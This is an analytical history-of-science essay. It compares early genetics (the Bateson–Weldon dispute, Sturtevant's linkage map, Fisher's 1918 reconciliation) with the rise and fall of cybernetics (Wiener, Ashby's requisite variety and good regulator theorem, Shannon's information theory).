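In 1903 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen published experiments on self-fertilising lines of beans, which complicated both sides' positions. Within such a line, large beans and small beans had offspring of the same average size. Smooth variation of the kind Weldon had photographed could therefore be real without being inherited. Johannsen later coined the word "gene" and distinguished an organism's genotype, its hereditary make-up, from its phenotype, its observable characters. According to Shan's *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry*,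 criticism from Pearson and Weldon helped prompt him to do so.

### Darbishire's mice and the debate of 1904

Mouse crosses looked like a way to settle the dispute. In 1902 Arthur Darbishire, a student of Weldon's, set out to test Mendel's theory by crossing albino mice with Japanese waltzing mice, a breed that spins in circles. The biometricians expected the theory to fail.

Darbishire's results were mixed. He concluded in his first report that Mendel's rule of dominance did not hold for the hybrids. In the second, he described some results that might agree with a form of Mendelism, but cautioned that this proved little. His third report concerned albinos born to two hybrid parents. Under Mendel's scheme, such an albino carries no factor for colour and should breed exactly like an albino from a pure line, whatever its grandparents looked like. Under Galton's fractions, its coloured ancestors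 should still affect its offspring. Darbishire's results did not support the claim that the two sorts of albino were alike in every respect. In his last report, he summarised all the crosses and drew no general conclusion about Mendelism.

In August 1904 the British Association for the Advancement of Science met in Cambridge. William Bateson, the Cambridge biologist who led the English Mendelians, presided over the zoological section. In his address he defended Mendelism and called the statistical approach "a misleading instrument". The next morning two of his collaborators reported that garden stocks and rabbits behaved as Mendel's theory predicted. Darbishire, who spoke between them, admitted that some of his mouse results also seemed to confirm the theory.

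Weldon replied that until someone had better experiments, it was wiser to keep to Galton and Pearson's descriptive statements than to invoke a germ-cell mechanism that nobody could demonstrate. Bateson answered that only Mendel's hypothesis could connect a huge number of facts that had seemed incoherent. Weldon reasonably wanted accuracy and few unsupported assumptions, while Bateson, just as reasonably, wanted scope and a simplicity that brings order to scattered facts, so the meeting was a fair example of the conflict between scientific values that Kuhn described.

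Pearson proposed a three-year truce, arguing that the controversy could be settled only by investigation, not debate. By his account, Bateson refused. According to *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics*, the chairman gave up trying to calm the audience and announced, "Let them fight it out!" Bateson's colleague Reginald Punnett later remembered the day as a complete victory, while Pearson remembered it as a waste of time, and neither judgment depended on a new experiment.

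Darbishire wrote a fable about the meeting, in which a young man tells two tribes of wizards that they may both be right and pleases neither. In 1905 and 1906 he argued that a physiological law and a statistical one could both be true, because Mendelism dealt with individual organisms and biometry with masses of them.

### Yule's argument that both could be right

George Udny Yule, a statistician who had worked under Pearson, had already made a more mathematical version of this argument in 1902. He found that if Mendel's hybrids and their descendants bred freely with one another, their 3:1 ratio would remain stable and the ancestral law would also hold.

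Knowing about more ancestors can improve a prediction even when every individual inherits by Mendel's rules alone. If $A$ and $a$ are equally common and everyone mates at random, a child whose family is unknown has a 1/4 chance of showing the recessive character. If both parents show the dominant character, each is $AA$ with probability 1/3 and $Aa$ with probability 2/3, so each passes on $a$ with probability 1/3, and the child's chance drops to 1/9. If all four grandparents showed the dominant character too, each parent passes on $a$ with probability 1/4, and the chance drops to 1/16.

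This reconciliation depended on stating the ancestral law loosely. Yule took it to mean only that knowing more about the ancestors makes predictions about offspring more exact. Two recessive parents have only recessive children, no matter who the grandparents were, so Galton's fixed fractions are wrong in that case. Yule regretted that his claim could not include the special laws of Galton and Pearson. He also pointed out that a statistical law might still work where dominance failed, and he hoped for a single theory that included both.

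Yule showed in 1902 that much of the quarrel between Bateson and Weldon was unnecessary, but the quarrel got worse. His argument was correct, and it was in print for people who could follow it, but it didn't suggest a next step for either man.

He was not right about everything. Walton and colleagues describe how, in 1908, he objected to a lecture by Punnett that a dominant character ought to keep spreading through a population, probably because he thought Mendel's theory required the two factors to be equally common. Punnett took the problem to the mathematician G. H. Hardy. If a share $p$ of all copies are $A$ and the rest, $q = 1 - p$, are $a$, then random mating gives

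$$p^2\,AA + 2pq\,Aa + q^2\,aa$$

and, as long as nothing else disturbs the population, the same proportions in each later generation. When $q$ is 0.1, for example, 1% of the population shows the recessive character, and it stays at 1%. Dominance alone does not make a character spread, and a wild population has no reason to show a 3:1 ratio. The German physician Wilhelm Weinberg reached the same result independently.

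### Were there two camps?

Shan thinks the labels "Mendelian" and "biometrician" fit early researchers of heredity badly. Yule belonged to neither side, and Darbishire ended up defending both. Even Weldon, supposedly an arch-biometrician, was writing a book called *Theory of Inheritance* when he died suddenly in 1906. In it he treated the mechanism of heredity as an aim equal to statistical description, and he wanted a new theory that would reconcile Galton with Mendel. By contrast, historians have often described the dispute as a war between the two sides that ended soon after Weldon's death, and some describe it as a contest between two of Kuhn's paradigms.

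Shan also doubts that the members of either group shared enough to have a paradigm. Bateson's followers had no agreed list of Mendelian principles, and Pearson did not publish a full statement of the ancestral law as the biometricians' theory until 1903. Many important people worked outside the English dispute, including Johannsen in Denmark and the chromosome researchers Theodor Boveri in Germany and Walter Sutton in the United States. Shan concludes that, if we use Kuhn's terms, the years before 1910 were pre-paradigmatic and the first paradigm in the study of heredity came out of Morgan's fly laboratory.

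Shan considers the objection that chemists also held different versions of the phlogiston theory and were still phlogistonists. He answers that neither Mendelism nor biometry had an explicit core of shared claims in the early 1900s. His case seems strong for the years up to 1904, though there was certainly a quarrel in which people took sides. Two histories of genetics published in 1965 don't mention the controversy. One is by Alfred Sturtevant, a member of the fly laboratory, who apparently did not think the controversy was how his field had reached its methods.

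### A cheap animal

By 1910 breeders had found Mendel's ratios in many species, but also a growing number of exceptions. Mendel had concluded that plants inherit each character independently of the others, but some characters were inherited together.

Thomas Hunt Morgan, a zoologist at Columbia University, doubted both Mendelism and natural selection. According to *Drosophila melanogaster*, a history of the fruit fly as a laboratory animal, he was looking for something cheaper than mice that he could breed in a small room. A colleague, Frank Lutz, introduced him to the fly, and Morgan began breeding it in 1909. Its advantages were mostly practical. A fly develops from egg to adult in ten days, according to Caltech's *The First Genetic-Linkage Map*, whereas Mendel had waited a year for each generation of peas. The Caltech account also mentions that Morgan kept hundreds of strains in quart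 milk bottles and that the fly has only four pairs of chromosomes.

In 1910 Morgan found white-eyed flies in a stock that normally had red eyes. At first only males had white eyes. Females have two X chromosomes, while males have one X and a much shorter Y, so he reasoned that the change must be in a factor on the X. Morgan had doubted the chromosome theory, but this result led him to support it. Three Columbia students, Sturtevant, Calvin Bridges and Hermann Muller, joined him, and the group found more mutants.

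*Technology in scientific practice* describes how the first flies brought into the laboratory already carried many mutations, which turned up unpredictably and spoiled the expected results. To make the flies useful, the group had to breed stocks in which a cross gave the same result each time. Weldon's complaint about Mendel's purified peas applies even more strongly to these flies. But once the stocks existed, a mutant remained useful long after its discovery, because other researchers could cross it with the next mutant to locate the new factor.

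### Sturtevant's map

Some of the factors on the X chromosome tended to be inherited together. In 1911, Morgan suggested that a female's two X chromosomes may swap segments when she makes eggs, a process called crossing over. If factors sit at fixed places along the chromosome, a swap is more likely to separate two that are far apart than two that are close together.

Sturtevant, still an undergraduate, saw that this made it possible to measure distance by counting flies. The recombination frequency of two factors is

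$$r = \frac{\text{offspring with a new combination of the two}}{\text{all offspring}}$$

and he let 1% stand for one unit of distance. For white eyes and miniature wings, ROTEL's *Calculating map distances with a dihybrid testcross* reports that one cross gave about 38%, and that when Sturtevant combined it with others he had 1,643 recombinants among 4,749 flies, or 34.6%. He drew the first map in a single night, neglecting his homework, and published it in 1913 after more experiments.

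If factors lie in a line in the order A, B, C, the distance from A to C should equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Nothing in the definition of $r$ guarantees this, so the flies could have shown that the idea was wrong. Sturtevant's percentages for five positions on the X chromosome allow several checks:

| Two shorter distances | Sum | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow body to white eyes 1.2, white eyes to vermilion eyes 30.0 | 31.2 | 32.2 |
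| Yellow body to vermilion eyes 32.2, vermilion eyes to miniature wings 3.0 | 35.2 | 35.5 |
| White eyes to vermilion eyes 30.0, vermilion eyes to miniature wings 3.0 | 33.0 | 34.6 |
| Yellow body to vermilion eyes 32.2, vermilion eyes to rudimentary wings 26.9 | 59.1 | 37.6 |

The first three sums come within two points of the direct measurement. The last is far off. Sturtevant blamed double crossing over, in which the chromosomes swap segments twice between the two outer factors. The second swap undoes the first, so the fly looks as though nothing happened. If $d$ is the share of offspring in which this occurs, the relation becomes

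$$r_{AC} = r_{AB} + r_{BC} - 2d$$

If breaks in the two stretches were independent, $d$ would be $0.322 \times 0.269$, or about 8.7%, and the expected total would fall from 59.1% to about 41.8%. That explains most of the gap to 37.6%, and sampling error or differences between crosses may account for the rest.

Sturtevant noticed that breaks are not fully independent. According to *Genetic Interference*, he found a break between yellow and white in 1 of 69 gametes that had no break between white and miniature, but in only 1 of 441 gametes that had one. One break makes another nearby less likely, which helps explain why short distances add up so well. He therefore built his map from the short distances, placing yellow at 0, white at 1.0, vermilion at 30.7, miniature at 33.7 and rudimentary at 57.6.

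This gave the group its own way to check its work. Anyone who found a new mutant on the X chromosome could cross it with two or three mapped ones, place it on the map, and predict its recombination frequencies with the others before making those crosses. If the predictions failed, either someone had miscounted or there was something new to explain. A later map in *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity*, the group's textbook, has dozens of factors and puts vermilion at 33.0 and miniature at 36.1. Both had moved by a little over two units since 1913, but they were still about three units apart.

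The group adopted this measure after its work had begun. Sturtevant found it in data that Morgan had collected for another purpose, and it was convincing because it passed a test it could have failed. Researchers could use it without knowing what genes were made of. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* describes the early gene as a conceptual tool for making predictions, whatever its physical basis might be. *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* has since provided an independent check by comparing one of the earliest X-chromosome maps with the positions of the same genes in the DNA. The two fit a straight line with an $r^2$ above 0.99.

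In 1916 Bridges studied rare females that showed their mothers' recessive X-linked characters, which the normal pattern of inheritance ruled out. If the mother's two X chromosomes had failed to separate, such a daughter would have received both, along with a Y from her father. Bridges looked at the females' cells under a microscope and always found two X chromosomes and a Y, as The Scientist's *Picturing Inheritance, 1916* recounts. He could use an exception to make a prediction and check it by looking at cells, whereas Bateson had often had to explain exceptions away.

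### A method more than a theory

C. Kenneth Waters argued in *What Was Classical Genetics?* (2004) that researchers in classical genetics, the field that grew from this work, shared a way of investigating as well as a theory. They looked for mutants that differed in some process, crossed them to find out how many genes were involved, mapped the genes, and combined mutants to learn more about the process. They could do this for questions that the theory of inheritance did little to answer, such as how an animal develops. Philosophers of science used to describe the field as a theory that researchers kept confirming and extending, which in Waters's view left out most of what organised the research.

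On Waters's account, classical geneticists explained differences between organisms. The white-eye factor explained why one fly had white eyes and another red when both had the same background and lived in the same conditions, but not how a fly makes an eye. This was a much smaller claim than "there is a gene for eye colour", and a cross could test it. It also let the Morgan group postpone Weldon's questions about the environment by keeping the environment fixed.

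Waters's argument fits the order of events well. Morgan's students were mapping genes while people still disputed how far Mendel's rules applied, and years before Fisher published a general Mendelian theory of graded characters such as height. The group did need some theory. Sturtevant's map makes sense only if factors lie in a line, an idea that came from Morgan's hypothesis about chromosomes. But this theory was small and had immediate consequences for the next cross, and a student could use it without taking a position on evolution or on Galton.

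### Fisher's reconciliation

Characters that vary by degree, such as height, still lacked a general Mendelian theory, because Yule's argument had covered only characters with two forms. In 1918 Fisher published *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, which derived the kind of correlations the biometricians had found from a large number of Mendelian factors.

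Suppose that many factors affect height, that a person has two copies of each, and that every copy adds or subtracts the same small amount. With one factor, there are three height classes. With ten factors and equally common copies, there are 21, from 0 "tall" copies to 20. About 18% of people fall in the middle class and about one in a million in the top class. Small effects of diet and illness would blur the classes into a smooth curve.

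The correlations follow from counting shared copies. If each copy of factor $i$ contributes a variance $v_i$, and mating is random, the total genetic variance is

$$V = \sum_i 2v_i$$

A child gets exactly one of its two copies of each factor from a given parent, so the covariance between them is $\sum_i v_i = V/2$. For a given grandparent, the chance that the child has one of that person's copies is 1/2, so the covariance is $V/4$, and it halves again with each generation. If the environment adds a variance $E$, then the correlation with an ancestor $n$ generations back is

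$$\rho_n = \frac{h^2}{2^n}, \qquad h^2 = \frac{V}{V+E}$$

Pearson asked in 1904 whether correlations with ancestors would shrink in a geometric series if Mendel was right. In this simple case they do, but dominance complicates the calculation, as does the tendency of tall people to marry each other. *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating* notes that Fisher went on to treat this second, harder problem in the same paper.

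Mendel's guess that less clear-cut characters follow the same rules now had a precise form. The mathematics showed that height could work this way, though not that it does. It also made the dispute of 1904 look like a disagreement about two levels of description, much as Darbishire had said but could not show.

Punnett reviewed the paper and admitted that he did not know enough mathematics to follow it. He thought such work had little to offer biologists yet, and compared it to problems about "weightless elephants upon frictionless surfaces". He had a point about the assumptions, since no real population is infinite or mates entirely at random. But Punnett, a leading Mendelian, saw little use in a paper that solved a problem that had divided his field for sixteen years. The fly group did not need Fisher's result for their crosses either, but it became a foundation for the mathematical study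 of evolution in populations.

### Could Weldon have won?

Radick thinks the success of Mendelism was something of an accident. In *Disputed Inheritance* he argues that Weldon's early death secured its success by leaving his *Theory of Inheritance* unfinished. If Weldon's book had come out, Radick suggests, biologists might have treated Mendel's patterns as a special case and used as their standard example a curve showing how the same hereditary make-up produces different results in different environments. Weldon had already described in 1902 how one could lengthen the spines of water fleas by changing either the variety or the water.

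Radick responds to several arguments that the Mendelian gene's success was inevitable. One is that three botanists converged on Mendel in 1900. Another is that the Soviet Union rejected Mendelian genetics under Trofim Lysenko, damaged its agriculture, and had to return to it. The third is that biotechnologists can now move a gene from a spider into a goat and get silk in the milk. Radick finds none of these decisive. The discovery of DNA's structure, for instance, relied much more on X-ray images and chemistry than on crosses. He accepts that the events of 1900 show several people were ready to do crossing experiments, but not that they had to put dominance at the centre of their teaching.

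The geneticist Brian Charlesworth replied in *Is Mendelism wrong?* (2025). He acknowledges the variability that Weldon emphasised, but objects to a return to "Weldonian genetics" and defends the importance of Mendel's rules and the experimental evidence for them. That evidence is a good reply to anyone who thinks the rules are false, but a weaker one to Radick's historical claim, because a rule can be true and still be a poor starting point for a textbook. Radick has also taught an undergraduate course written as if Weldon had won. The course shows that genetics can be taught that way, but it does not show that researchers in 1906 could have built a field on Weldon's approach.

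By Radick's own account, the Morgan group's work in the fly room would have gone ahead almost unchanged even if Weldon had prevailed over Bateson, perhaps appearing in a book called *The Mechanism of Weldonian Heredity*. If so, the choice between Bateson and Weldon mattered less to the growth of the field than the flies did. Its larger effect was on what geneticists told students and the public about the environment.

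Weldon's own programme probably would not have grown as fast as Morgan's. To draw his kind of curve, a researcher has to compare animals with the same heredity under different conditions, so the work needs uniform stocks just as Morgan's did. It also requires raising and measuring more groups, since ten varieties in five environments make fifty. Weldon may have had the better general picture of heredity, but a student who joined Morgan could map a new gene after a few crosses, and nobody has yet described a comparably short project for a student of Weldon's.

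## Why did cybernetics leave lasting results but no lasting field?

Cybernetics began in the 1940s as an attempt to explain purposeful behaviour in animals, machines and societies through feedback and information. Within a few years it had attracted prominent mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists, a much grander start than Morgan's fly room had. Engineers and neuroscientists still use many of its results, but cybernetics has largely vanished as an independent discipline, according to a 2016 review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine.

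### Purpose as feedback

The mathematician Norbert Wiener came to cybernetics through work on anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes several seconds to reach an aircraft, so a gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be by then. The historian Andrew Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast this position from tracking data. The device predicted little better than simpler designs, and the military never put it into service. But working on it led them to ask how anything, living or not, steers towards a goal.

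In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), the first of them a physiologist, proposed to study an object only through its inputs and outputs, ignoring what it is made of. They counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement is orderly without being directed at a final condition. They were mainly interested in negative feedback, in which the difference between an object's current state and its goal controls what the object does next. They called behaviour of this kind "teleological", a word scientists distrusted because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. Negative feedback requires no such causes, since the torpedo turns in response to where its target is now.

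Feedback can also go wrong. Suppose a machine measures its error $e_t$ at each step and corrects by $g$ times that amount:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-g)\,e_t$$

With $g = 0.5$, an error of 10 shrinks to 5 and then 2.5. With $g = 2.5$, it becomes −15, then 22.5, and the machine swings more widely each time. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed a very similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. A patient's hand is steady at rest, but when the patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings further and further until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The conjecture was good because physiologists could investigate it.

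The larger claim in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", that all purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback, was weaker, because the paper itself describes a frog that strikes at a fly too fast for any new signal from the fly to correct the movement.

In a second founding paper, also published in 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts treated a nerve cell as a switch that fires when enough of its inputs fire. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, and "or" if it needs only one. An input that blocks firing supplies "not", so a network of such cells can work out any finite logical formula. Real nerve cells are more complicated, but people could prove things about these simplified ones. Bhutani and Sanaria, surveying the history of AI, credit the paper with starting research on neural networks.

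From 1946 to 1953, the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation brought people with these interests together at ten conferences. Hugh Dubberly and Paul Pangaro, in an essay for a Walker Art Center catalogue, list the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson among the participants, along with Wiener, McCulloch, the mathematician John von Neumann and the engineer Claude Shannon. Wiener named the subject after the Greek word for a steersman. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) made him famous, although he himself described it as more or less technical.

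### Analogies and machines

The participants had no agreed measure of success. Many valued analogies that held across disciplines, such as the one between the patient's hand and the badly damped machine. Heinz von Foerster, who edited the conference record, hoped shared models would become a common language for the sciences. Bateson thought feedback solved the problem of purpose, a mystery since Aristotle.

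Analogies were also easy to stretch. In 1950 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave a dry, technical paper on how far speech can be distorted before listeners stop understanding it, with graphs of frequency and clipping. According to History of Anthropology Review, Mead recast it as being about communication between speakers of different languages. It is hard to see what measurements could have replaced Licklider's graphs in that version, though the idea may well have been interesting.

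Others built machines, such as the homeostat, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the current sent to the other units. If a magnet strayed too far from the centre, a switch changed that unit's connections at random, and kept changing them until all four magnets settled. If someone reversed a connection, the machine could find a new stable arrangement. So a machine can adapt by searching at random and stopping when it is stable. The homeostat did not show whether brains work the same way, and random search becomes much slower as units are added. If each unit has an even chance of landing on a good setting, and all the settings must be good at once, four units need about 16 tries on average and forty need about a trillion.

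In a 2025 talk, *Pickering's Cybernetics*, Pickering said that such projects, rather than the abstract ideas about feedback, gave the field its reach. The public watched Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" on television, and Gordon Pask drew an audience on Saturday nights. But researchers had no common test for a homeostat and a tortoise, and one was not much help in building the other. Most cybernetic machines served more as good demonstrations than as tools for further research, whereas a new fruit-fly mutant helped the next researcher locate the next gene.

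### Twelve disturbances and four responses

Theorems might have provided a firmer standard. The best known is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he explained as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance picks a row of a table. A regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The regulator's goal is to produce as few different outcomes as possible. The law depends mainly on the condition that no outcome appears twice in the same column. A regulator that always gives the same response therefore gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

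Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 4 responses. Each outcome appears at most once per column, so it appears at most four times in the whole table. The regulator has to take one entry from each of 12 rows, and must therefore accept at least $12/4 = 3$ different outcomes. With $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses, the minimum is $r/c$, rounded up. Ashby preferred to take logarithms, which gives

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

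where $V_O$, $V_D$ and $V_R$ are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses. In the example, using base 2, this is $3.58 - 2 = 1.58$, the logarithm of 3.

The minimum is only a limit, and an unfavourable table may keep the regulator well above it. It is reachable in some cases. Imagine a water bath that something heats by anywhere from 0 to 11 whole degrees, and a cooler that can remove 0, 1, 2 or 3:

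| Degrees of heating | Degrees of cooling | Degrees too warm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 8 |

This leaves three outcomes, but it doesn't always keep the water bath as close to the target temperature as possible. When the heating is 4 degrees, the cooler does nothing, although it could have reduced the excess to 1 degree. An owner would rather cool as far towards zero excess as possible each time. That produces nine outcomes instead of three, but it lowers the average excess from 4 degrees to 3 if all 12 disturbances are equally likely. The number of outcomes is a proxy for good regulation, but not always a close one. The law is more useful when only one outcome is acceptable, because the regulator then needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

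The condition about columns can also fail. If an outcome may appear up to $k$ times in a column, the minimum drops to $r/(kc)$. In the water bath, insulation might give three different amounts of outside heat the same effect, so four responses could in principle handle all 12 disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes this as buffering.

Ashby wrote that his law "owes nothing to experiment", since it concerns the possible arrangements of a rectangular table, so nobody can refute it by building a cleverer machine. But it applies to a real system only if someone shows that the system can be described by the right sort of table. Ashby's small example was a press photographer with 20 distinct subjects, whose camera needs 20 settings, and he admitted that the law is trite in such cases. His large example was Hitler, whose power to regulate Germany amounted,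 he wrote, to "just 1 man-power, and no more". That depends on what one counts as Hitler's responses and on how many disturbances his officials dealt with in his name. Ashby left the truth of the statement to future tests and praised it for being exact, but it was exact only because he had not described the table, which was the hard part.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes on *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls Ashby's law of requisite variety a very simple theorem with truly profound consequences. That description seems fair for a communication channel, where an engineer can measure how many distinct signals get through, but it seems too strong for a dictatorship.

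### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They wrote that their theorem turned model-making from optional to compulsory. They thought it gave neurology a theoretical foundation, because a brain that regulates well enough to keep its owner alive must learn by building models of its environment. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports more than 1,700 citations of the paper.

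Their proof is short. A system is in state $s$, a regulator gives response $r$, perhaps partly at random, and together these fix an outcome $z = \psi(r, s)$. Conant and Ashby define the best regulator as one that makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time.

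Now suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. If A is at least as common as B overall, the regulator could make the outcomes more predictable by always producing A in that state. For example, if A occurs 60% of the time and B 40%, and half of the B cases come from this state, switching changes the split to 80% and 20% and lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.72. A best regulator must therefore get a single outcome in each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator may as well always use the same one, so its response is a function of the state, $r = h(s)$.

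That is the whole result, and the function $h$ is the "model". It falls short of the title in several ways:

- The theorem does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that one which picks at random among equally good responses can do just as well. They call such regulators "unnecessarily complex".
- Almost anything counts as a model. If one response works in every state, $h$ is constant, and a switch stuck in the right position is a model of the system.
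- The proof gives the regulator the system's exact state. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), points out that the regulator could then just copy its input, so it has no need to reconstruct anything.
- Low entropy need not mean success. Conant and Ashby introduce regulation with a hunter shooting at a pheasant, but if the possible outcomes are "hit" and "miss", a hunter who always misses has an entropy of zero.

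Wentworth thought the title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He also proved a result closer to the slogan. In his version, the regulator receives information in two stages and should store as little of the first batch as possible. The second batch determines which of many decision problems the regulator faces. If there are enough different problems, the smallest memory that still allows the best decisions stores exactly the probabilities of the system's states given the first batch. That memory deserves to be called a model, but a thermostat meets none of these conditions.

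Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, changed the meaning of "model" instead. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states forever. They prove that an observer can then describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently in response to what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial. An agent with only one internal state, for instance, has one belief and never changes it. The theorem can therefore account for simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model inside, which had looked like counterexamples to the original slogan. It also means that the model depends partly on how the observer chooses to describe the agent.

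Anyone who knew some probability theory could have checked Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof in an afternoon. It was harder to judge whether their definitions of "good" and "model" matched what readers would take the words to mean. The published complaints that Virgo and colleagues cite on this point are blog posts from 2016 and 2021. Conant and Ashby had been open about almost all of this, and even remarked that one could make nearly any assertion true by adjusting the definitions.

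### The bandwagon

Shannon's theory of communication, which he published in 1948, had a clearer way of being useful. He defined information as the uncertainty that a message removes and ignored what the message means. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* includes one of his examples. A source sends the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. An obvious code uses two binary digits for every letter. If an engineer instead writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, the average length is

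$$\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac14(2) + \tfrac18(3) + \tfrac18(3) = 1.75$$

and no code that preserves the message can do better on average. The theory set a target, and anyone could see whether a code reached it.

People soon applied the vocabulary to much vaguer subjects. Shannon objected in a one-page editorial, "The Bandwagon", in 1956. Noll's *Claude E. Shannon* quotes him warning that the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics or other social sciences. His colleague John Pierce was harsher in a 1961 passage, reproduced in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016). He described much of the psychological work as attaching new terms to old and vague ideas in the hope of clarifying them by "sympathetic magic".

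Ashby warned readers that Shannon's theorems assume a complete list of possibilities, whose probabilities add up to 1. For sources like those in Ashby's book, the theorems also assume that the next step depends only on the present state, and that the system has run long enough to settle down. Telephone systems usually meet these conditions, but animals often don't. Ashby wrote that a slight change in the assumptions could turn a statement from "rigorously true to ridiculously false". So some people in cybernetics understood the limits of the mathematics, but the field had no way to make its more enthusiastic members respect them.

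### Where the parts went

Shannon's theory became part of ordinary communications engineering, where people could measure how much a code compressed a message or how many errors it corrected. Feedback belonged to control engineering, where a controller either holds a machine steady or lets it oscillate. Control engineers had studied feedback well before Wiener's book, so cybernetics deserves credit more for spreading the idea than inventing it. Control engineers also took up a version of Conant and Ashby's slogan, called the "internal model principle", though their proofs of it need fairly strong assumptions of their own.

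McCulloch and Pitts's model of nerve cells as switches passed into computer science and eventually, much changed, into neural networks, where people could test whether a network learned its task. In *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2017), David Auerbach suggests that deep learning's success vindicated Wiener's picture of minds as creatures embedded in their surroundings. This probably gives Wiener too much credit, because a network that labels photographs inherits the simplified nerve cell but has no body to look after and may never act on its surroundings.

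Neuroscientists kept the measurements of information and models of feedback from cybernetics, and could check both against recordings from nerve cells. In his notes on *Cybernetics* (1996), Shalizi thinks people would once have hailed *Spikes*, a textbook on how nerve cells encode information, as a masterwork of biological cybernetics, but that now it is just good neuroscience.

Most of the work that kept the name "cybernetics" had no such tests. From the late 1960s, von Foerster and others developed second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system under study and emphasizes language, conversation and ethics. Pickering says that second-order cybernetics and Stafford Beer's management theory now dominate the cybernetics societies, and he finds neither very exciting. The lack of tests may partly be a selection effect. Once a group of cyberneticians had a reliable way to check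 one another's work, they could get jobs, journals and students in an established discipline, and had little reason to keep the old label.

### Why the field declined

Dubberly and Pangaro date the peak of cybernetics to about 1970 and attribute its disappearance to absorption by other fields. The historian Ronald Kline's book *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) puts the decline earlier, in the 1960s, according to the review *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*. Absorption explains well why the results lasted, but less well why cybernetics didn't survive as a field, since physicists have been bringing their methods to chemistry and biology for a century and physics departments still exist.

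Shalizi argues that cybernetics had little subject matter of its own between general mathematical theory and the details of particular systems. If it is the study of all possible machines, it becomes the same thing as the theory of dynamical systems or of computation. If it is the study of communication and control, it covers nerves, amplifiers and governments, which work quite differently in detail. They share only very general features, such as the need for a channel to carry information, and a person can learn those in a week.

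Pickering likes cybernetics far more than Shalizi does, but his evidence supports the same conclusion. He sees in its machines, and the homeostat in particular, a vision of the world as something people can never fully know and must keep adapting to. He also says that no cybernetician ever wrote this down, that they "were all doing their own things", and that he had made up his own story of what they had in common. The story may be a good one, but researchers in 1955 can't have chosen their next problem using a shared outlook that a historian had to supply decades later.

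Over-broad claims surely did some damage, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because early artificial intelligence researchers made equally broad ones. Mitchell's *Symbols versus Cybernetics* recounts that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which launched AI as a field, proposed to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. AI researchers later disappointed their funders more than once, but their field survived.

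AI and cybernetics were rivals from the beginning. Benjamin Peters, in another review of Kline's book, notes that John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, said they invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to set their work apart from cybernetics. AI then replaced cybernetics within computer science. It is less clear that cybernetics declined for lack of money. The CIA helped to found the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, and the US Air Force partly paid for Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper. Von Foerster's laboratory at the University of Illinois, where Ashby had worked, stayed open until 1974. AI researchers also had the advantage of working mostly with programs for general-purpose computers. A student could run someone else's program and change it, which was much harder to do with a homeostat.

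Personal quarrels probably mattered to the decline of cybernetics because so much depended on a few people. In 1952 Wiener cut off contact with McCulloch and Pitts for private reasons, which ended one of the field's most promising collaborations. Auerbach also mentions a 1954 letter in which Wiener bluntly rejected work by Herbert Simon, who was trying to use cybernetic ideas in economics and soon became a leader of AI. These episodes can't have caused the decline directly, since it began a decade or more later. In Kline's account, as Auerbach summarises it, cybernetics faded when its leading figures died and younger researchers were less sympathetic. A field with standard training can lose its founders without much trouble, as genetics did.

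Pickering describes the great unsolved problem of cybernetics as the social one of finding the work a regular institutional home. He would like new meetings, academic units and even universities, with roboticists, artists and Buddhists among the members. More institutions would have helped some people keep working, but it is not obvious what the members would have taught one another's students.

Shalizi originally thought that losing the field had done little harm, because its useful ideas had become common knowledge wherever anyone needed them. In 2021 he decided this had been too optimistic. Even the idea that one cannot control something without an effective feedback channel had not reached everyone who could have used it.

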